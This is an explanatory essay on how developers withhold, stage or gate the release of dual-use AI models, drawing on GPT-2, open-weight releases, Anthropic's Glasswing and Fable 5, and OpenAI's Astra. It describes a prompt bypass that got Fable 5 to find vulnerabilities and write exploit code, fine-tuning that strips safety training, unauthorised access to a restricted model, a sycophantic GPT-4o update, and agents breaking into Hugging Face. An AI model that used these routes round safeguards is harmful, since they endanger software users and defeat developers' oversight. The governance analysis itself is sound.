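# Withholding, releasing and reproducing dual-use generative models

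## What is released when a model is released

A generative model is a computer program trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, images, software code or other material. Some of these models are useful but also dangerous if misused, so their developers do not always release them to the public. For this reason, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In 2026 its rival Anthropic at first let only a small group of partners use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside groups rebuild, copy or catch up with withheld models. How much a developer achieves by withholding a model depends on which parts it keeps and what outsiders can do with the rest.

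### The parts of a model

The most important part of a release is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them. The program code specifies the calculation that turns an input into an output, and the weights are the constants in that calculation. The money spent on developing a model goes into producing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment involving over 100 experts, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone with a copy of the weights gets the result of that spending for the price of the hardware to run the model.

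Weights alone, though, are just a long list of numbers, and a usable release has to include a few smaller things. For language models, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. With these, an outsider can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next unit of text, whereas a visitor to a chat website sees only the text that comes out after any hidden processing the company has added.

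Training data lets outsiders check whether a model's biases come from its sources, or whether benchmark questions were in the training set, which would inflate the model's score. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that weights alone are not enough for this research.

A release can include inference code, which runs a finished model, and training code, which makes a new one. It can also include a written description of the method, usually a technical paper and a "model card" that outlines the data, the training and the test results. These documents typically contain too little detail to replicate a model, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), but they make the attempt easier.

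*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what can be released into three groups by purpose: the model itself, components for analysing its risks, and components for replicating it. The groups overlap, because making an identical model requires all of the original training data, which the paper places under risk analysis. Developers withhold the risk-analysis components over concerns about intellectual property, consent and privacy, and the replication components over concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse.

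Most models called "open source" are open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers keep the training data and usually the training code. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples. Outsiders can run, alter and pass on such a model but cannot recreate it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A few developers publish everything. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 as an example, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss project that releases its weights, code and every training dataset.

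### Dual use

A dual-use model has abilities that are useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. In software security, for example, a program that finds an unknown flaw in a browser helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for such flaws, reportedly foiled a real attack in 2025, but similar tools may also help attackers.

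Harmful and legitimate uses overlap, which makes it hard to block only the harmful ones. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. When Hugging Face used leading closed models to investigate, their safeguards classed its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

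In biology, a dual-use ability can be as ordinary as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A vaccine researcher needs that ability, and so would someone trying to grow a pathogen. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Doing well on such a test falls far short of producing a working weapon, but a model that does well will help either user unless something outside the test distinguishes between them.

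### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a model along a gradient of six positions, ordered by openness. The more open the release, the easier it is for outsiders to study the system and the harder it is for the developer to control it. In the table, an API (application programming interface) is a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on a small set of examples, to change its behaviour.

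| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement and some chosen samples, if the developer publishes any | Everything |
| Staged release | Use a smaller version or a limited service first, and more later | Look for misuse between steps; delay or cancel the next step |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app and read the answers | Monitor use, refuse requests, patch the model, revoke accounts, close the service |
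| API access | Send requests from their own software; sometimes fine-tune the model | The same as for hosted access, including limits on each customer's volume of requests |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model on their own machines | Screen the first downloaders, offer a corrected version, ask websites to remove copies |
| Fully open | All of that, and also study the data and retrain the model | Offer a corrected version, ask websites to remove copies |

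Staged release differs from the other five entries in this list because it is a schedule rather than a level of access. GPT-2 began as a staged release and eventually became available to download. Gated access, which means letting in only approved users, can also apply at more than one level, since a developer can gate a website, an API or a download.

Gating a download is the weakest way to restrict access to a model, because approved users can pass the file on without the developer seeing. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant for approved researchers but was effectively public by March 2023. Staged releases can also leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned to run its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

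The controls on a hosted model are fairly ordinary business procedures. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking how risky and open-ended it was, and said it would cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam or deception. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and to ban their accounts, partly because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees. These controls do not make a hosted model safe, because users talk such models out of their safeguards, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning API. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, concede that this fine-tuning attack is possible, but reply that the host can detect it and revoke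 access.

Developers lose control unevenly along the release gradient. They lose very little when they move from a website to an API, but nearly every means of intervening when they offer the model as a download. Zhang therefore draws the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

### What changes when the weights are public

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones.

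- More people have access. Formal limits on who may use the weights are hard to enforce, though practical ones remain, since a very large model takes costly hardware and some skill to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect this to concentrate the risk from the largest open models among well-resourced actors.
- Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it, prune it, or store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines. They can also train its safety behaviour away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.
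- They can run it locally. A hospital or a bank can use the model without sending confidential records to another company.
- The developer cannot take access back. It can stop handing out the weights, and ask distributors to stop, but the copies already out there keep working.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate use. By default it sees nothing of what people do with the model. There is a partial exception: many users rent a ready-made service from a company that hosts open models, and that company knows which models it is running, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it.

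Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer can neither recall the copies nor monitor their use. A developer that has made a mistake with a hosted model can repair or withdraw it for everyone at once, or find the people who are misusing it and shut them out. The first remedy depends on recall and the second on monitoring, so neither is available once the weights are released.

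*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but anyone who had deliberately removed the safeguards would presumably have kept using their modified copy.

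Release is irreversible in the sense that existing copies can't be recalled, but takedowns still help. When a site like Hugging Face removes a model, casual users may not find another copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for many of those with malicious intent. Motivated people will get the model from someone who kept the file.

Testing before release only partly makes up for the lack of remedies afterwards. Once a developer has tested and released a model, others fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to software tools, and Toh and Jain argue that the original test results do not carry over to the resulting systems. The developer therefore has to make a permanent release decision without being able to test everything that will be built from the model.

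A developer can also release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", and their statement is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote their framework. All else equal, this favours waiting, because a developer that waits keeps both options, but outsiders go without the model in the meantime. Outsiders can also benefit from a release being permanent. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to remain available, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire theirs.

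### Safety, commerce and computing cost

Developers withhold models for at least three kinds of reason. OpenAI gave all three in 2020 when it explained why it was selling access to its GPT-3 models through an API instead of open-sourcing them. It said that selling access paid for its research, and that the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used them directly. It also said that an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because it could adjust access if a model turned out to have harmful applications.

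In another version of the argument from computing cost, the developer limits access because it lacks the machines to serve everyone who would want the model.

Outsiders can't easily tell why a developer withholds a model's weights, because keeping them on its own servers lets a company block abusers, charge for each request and deny competitors a free copy. The motive matters because a developer worried about misuse should open up access once its safeguards improve, while one protecting its revenue may not. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* observes that some leading firms present stricter licensing as responsible gatekeeping. This can be both sincere and good for business. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model is too dangerous to release, because that generally requires access to the model.

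The best available clue to why a company withholds a model is probably what it gives up by doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to such a sacrifice in an October 2026 post, reported in Constantin's (2026) *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place, and that the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months over competitors. This seems to count against a purely commercial motive, but Anthropic gave up sales only if it had the computing capacity to make them. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, a hostile blog post, repeats a claim from an OpenAI memo that Anthropic was short of capacity. The claim is weak evidence because it comes second-hand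 from a competitor, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) acknowledged that he was taking Anthropic's word about the danger. He did so because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs, the biggest technology and security firms had agreed to cooperate, and a bluff would quickly have backfired. These are decent reasons to think the danger was real, but they leave open whether it was the only motive. The motive is unsettled even in the oldest case, GPT-2. After seven years, Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, was still unsure whether OpenAI had held the model back out of worry or as a marketing gimmick, though he leaned towards worry.

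## Staged release and gated access

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February 2019 it released only the smallest, saying it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months and kept a full account of what it did during that time.

### GPT-2 in four steps

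Larger models generally write more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be easier to misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that releasing a smaller model first let the company study it before deciding whether to release a stronger one. The delay also gave researchers time to develop countermeasures and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read.

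| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 | None reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes; a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing unreleased models; a first report on the release | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report | 6.91 |

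OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, either by sending them the model under a non-commercial agreement or by letting them request text through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested how well software can recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

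The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. In their first study, they had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real *New York Times* article and picked the few most readable continuations. Readers found about 66% of the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible, and about 75% of those from the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real newspaper. In August, OpenAI described this research in the same announcement that released the 774-million-parameter model, and said the results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

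Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without the hand-picking, which is closer to how a spammer would work. They combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into the score in the table. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI concluded from the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 that the largest model added little to what people could already download, so releasing it should do little extra harm.

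That argument depends on OpenAI having already released the 774-million-parameter model. A developer that compares each release only with the one before can end up releasing a very capable model without ever approving a large increase in risk. Staged release is safer than this only if the developer checks, between releases, that the models already out are doing no serious harm.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 mainly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there talked about misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch. It later saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but nobody writing code for either. This is decent evidence about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, but very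 weak evidence about state-sponsored groups. OpenAI considered those groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and admitted it could not devote much effort to tracking them.

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. In May it published a simple detector based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The detector classified 88% of samples correctly when the text came from the smallest model but only 74% when it came from the largest. Guessing would have scored 50%. By November OpenAI had built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text.

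Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector used on its own, and in August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed detector would need about 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 950 of the machine-written posts but also flag 4,950 posts written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

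Solaiman and colleagues also found that a detector trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's, while one trained on the large model's text worked well on both. This is a problem for staged release because outsiders get the small model first, and detectors trained on its text would work less well on the larger models. OpenAI partly solved the problem in May by publishing sample text from all four sizes, including two it was still withholding.

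The most worrying result came from the Middlebury Institute, where researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). The resulting models produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of this text, but it rarely labelled human writing as machine-generated. If it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, an investigator would therefore have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

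OpenAI released the largest model anyway, and by then withholding it would have achieved less than in February. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, OpenGPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. OpenAI had described the method and released the smaller versions, so motivated people could build the largest one themselves. Other developers had also released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

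The staged release of GPT-2 is hard to interpret as a test of the practice. In August OpenAI had said that partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plans for the largest one, but neither did. The partners may have found nothing serious enough, or perhaps no plausible finding would have stopped the release, since other groups could build and release a similar model themselves. The nine months produced useful research on detection and a reusable agreement for sharing models. Other developers also adopted the practice. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, which can both write and detect fake news.

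### Structured access

A staged release normally ends with the developer publishing the weights. In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and controls how people interact with it. The aim is to prevent wide access to dangerous abilities while still allowing safe uses. Shevlane argued that the developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier when the model runs on the developer's computers than on the user's, so he favoured cloud services.

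OpenAI used structured access on a small scale in 2019, when it let some partners request text from GPT-2 without having the model, and on a large scale a year later with the GPT-3 API. This approach lets a developer give a bank's security team one set of permissions and a student another, and revise both as it learns more, so it doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough for everybody. However, someone has to vet applicants, monitor use and deal with complaints for as long as the model is in service.

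### Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied a strict version of this on 7 April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

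Partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Partners used it through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could send it requests but did not receive its weights.

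Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), the company predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It reported that its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, but said that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what the model found. The value of the head start therefore depends heavily on the speed of ordinary software maintenance.

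In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

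### One model as two products

Anthropic also said on 2 June that a general release would need very robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic did not explain what had changed in a week. The most likely explanation is that the two statements used different standards. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the safeguards it launched were strong and, by its own account, imprecise.

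The June release consisted of one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations already using Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so the weaker model also received some harmless questions, including, for a time, most questions about biology and chemistry.

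In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic then paid outsiders to try to evade the classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. It therefore began keeping all traffic to these models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days.

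Under Glasswing, an organisation had either the whole model or nothing. The split improves on this because Anthropic can remove safeguards one field at a time. It planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order from the US government on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

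Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company later learned. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report and acted on it.

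Anthropic maintained that the bypass was trivial. As it understood the technique, a user asked the model to read a piece of software and fix any flaws. It reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. These claims call for some caution, because Anthropic was defending its own product and its statement of 12 June had mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and no exploit code. But Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, had tried the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Inventing this would have been risky, because the department controlled Anthropic's exports.

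The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent requests during routine coding.

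Anthropic had to agree to a set of security commitments before the Commerce Department would remove its licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Anthropic's own list includes giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research.

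The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which nobody can do with released weights. But the government was worried about foreigners, and the only available way to cut them off also cut off Americans. Paying customers lost their service over a fault that, if Anthropic's tests are right, added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

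### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI opened its strongest cyber tools to more people than Anthropic did, and relied more on checking who they were. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company would extend its access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

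By August, many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. It also split its Daybreak programme into two access tiers to give approved users abilities suited to their work, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

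OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it put in the highest risk category for cybersecurity under its safety framework. This means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing, then began it on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, then to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days.

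The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to the fuller cyber abilities and planned to admit more people through Daybreak.

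OpenAI's release of Astra resembles that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both cases the public gets a powerful model with its hacking abilities blocked, and vetted defenders get more of those abilities. But Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got anything of its class. The first Daybreak organisations had Astra for only days before its public release, so OpenAI was in effect relying almost entirely on its safeguards, with very little head start for defenders if those failed.

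Astra's general use has since grown. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added a section to its safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The status of the fuller cyber version is less clear. A benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, includes a score for GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI had probably built a dedicated cyber model by then. The table doesn't show how many people may use it.

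### How restrictions fail

Stability AI and Meta each restricted a model's weights to researchers, and both sets of weights leaked. Stability AI gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion's weights from 10 August 2022, and someone leaked them before the public release on 22 August. Even without the leak, 12 days would have left hardly any time for the kind of study that OpenAI had spread over nine months. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. In both cases, a single leak made the restriction pointless. Vetting can make a leak less likely, but the chance grows with each person a developer approves.

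Gated access through an API removes that weakness, because approved users never hold the weights, but it has others, including unauthorised use. A small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly because they guessed where the model was located. When the story appeared, they had been using it continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and they still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

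The intrusion was embarrassing for Anthropic, which considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and it would have been far worse if the intruders had had more serious aims. But the group had only gained use of the model, which Anthropic could end once it found how they got in. It could not have done so if they had stolen the weights. The length of the access is more troubling, because the advantage of hosting is that the developer can see misuse and stop it. The public learned of this intrusion from journalists.

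Vetting and safeguards also protect against different people. A bypass like Amazon's works on the public model, where anyone can try it, while the contractor's friends got around the vetting and reached a model with fewer safeguards. Expanding a restricted programme makes vetting harder. A few dozen large companies are easy to identify, but thousands of individuals are much more likely to include an impostor or a careless employee.

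In August Anthropic found a way to expand access that partly avoids this trade-off. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the greatest risk to people who can talk to the model directly and steer it. Anthropic therefore began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. This lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, because a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code.

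### Who gets access

OpenAI chose four academic groups to study what could go wrong with GPT-2. Project Glasswing's partners mostly received a tool to use in their own businesses, so the choice of partners matters commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can compete. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were both launch partners, while a smaller rival left off the list had to do without the best available tool for finding flaws.

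Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. This doesn't prove favouritism, because so much other software depends on theirs that any sensible list would include them. But a private company chose the partners, and the published criteria are broad enough to justify many other lists.

The US government has also become a gatekeeper. Anthropic said it was planning wider access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government, and after the June suspension it needed government approval to restore its partners' access. Some American organisations regained access first, while Anthropic was still negotiating for its other domestic partners and its international ones. A foreign electricity company in the programme therefore had reason to wonder whether it could rely for its defences on a model that another country's government might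 switch off.

By June Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project was therefore serving at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic has since made it easier to apply. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in October the company launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, so that security teams can request the level of access that suits their work, and moved the Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access. By November it had a similar programme for life scientists, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to these programmes if the public model's safeguards obstruct legitimate work.

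An application process favours people who have an employer, a security team and time to fill in forms. The volunteers who maintain some of the most widely used open-source software often have none of these, and small hospitals and water companies are in a similar position. Anthropic created a $35 million fund for volunteer maintainers in August, but it pays in Claude credits, goes to organisations that help maintainers, and began with a small number of large grants. Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect favours big suppliers. This is defensible because one fix in a supplier's product can protect thousands of its customers. But it doesn't help with old or custom-built systems that no large supplier maintains, and a small organisation that runs one has to find out about these programmes and apply for itself.

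## How developers decide whether to release

A developer choosing between open weights, gated access and no release first has to estimate how much harm each option would cause. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

For a single kind of attack, the calculation is short:

marginal risk = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

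In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and 2% succeed. Releasing a new model would raise the success rate to 3%, adding 10 break-ins a year to the existing 20. But if criminals can already download another model that raises the rate to 2.9%, 29 break-ins would happen anyway, and the release would add only one.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that makes an attack easier may lead more people to try it. If attempts in the first case rose to 1,500, then 45 would succeed and the release would add 25 break-ins rather than 10. Developers can't observe any of these numbers before a release, so they compare models' scores on tests of relevant skills and treat a small difference in scores as a sign of a small difference in harm.

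Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more careful procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

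They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models let people with no special skill make them on a laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed people.

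The first of these verdicts, from 2024, was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Project Glasswing has given its members that access, but patching has not kept up with the vulnerabilities they find, so the verdict is probably out of date.

More generally, comparing each new model only with those already released can hide their combined harm. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the criminals' success rate by 0.1 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 3% in total. Every developer can truthfully report that its release adds only one break-in a year, but together the releases add ten. OpenAI made this kind of argument for releasing the largest GPT-2.

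One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. Kapoor and colleagues' second and third steps describe a world without open models, so the tenth developer would measure from 2% and report ten extra break-ins. But Kapoor and colleagues also accept other reference points, and a developer that wants to release has an obvious reason to pick the best model already available. A fixed baseline also attributes to the tenth developer nine break-ins that would happen even if it withheld its model. That developer can prevent only one break-in by acting alone, while all ten developers could prevent ten by acting together, as could a government with a rule that bound them all.

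Small increases also might not accumulate, because defenders adapt between releases. This is plausible where fixes are quick, but much less so for a hospital that runs old software.

A third reply is to set an absolute limit alongside the comparison. A rule against any open release that takes the success rate above 2.5% would stop the drift halfway, however small the next step. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend considering absolute risk because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. An absolute limit doesn't restrain a developer that ignores it, and once one does, the others gain little safety by complying. This is still the most convincing of the three replies, because the result doesn't depend on who releases first.

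A developer with a sound estimate of marginal risk still has to decide whether to release the model. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their steps for estimating marginal risk provide no way to weigh it against the benefits of release, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. The steps also cover only risks that someone has already identified.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

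OpenAI combined an absolute limit with a marginal comparison when it released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. They therefore used worst-case fine-tuning, training their own model towards misuse in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become.

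OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker with its own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

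Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks in which an attacker must combine many steps.

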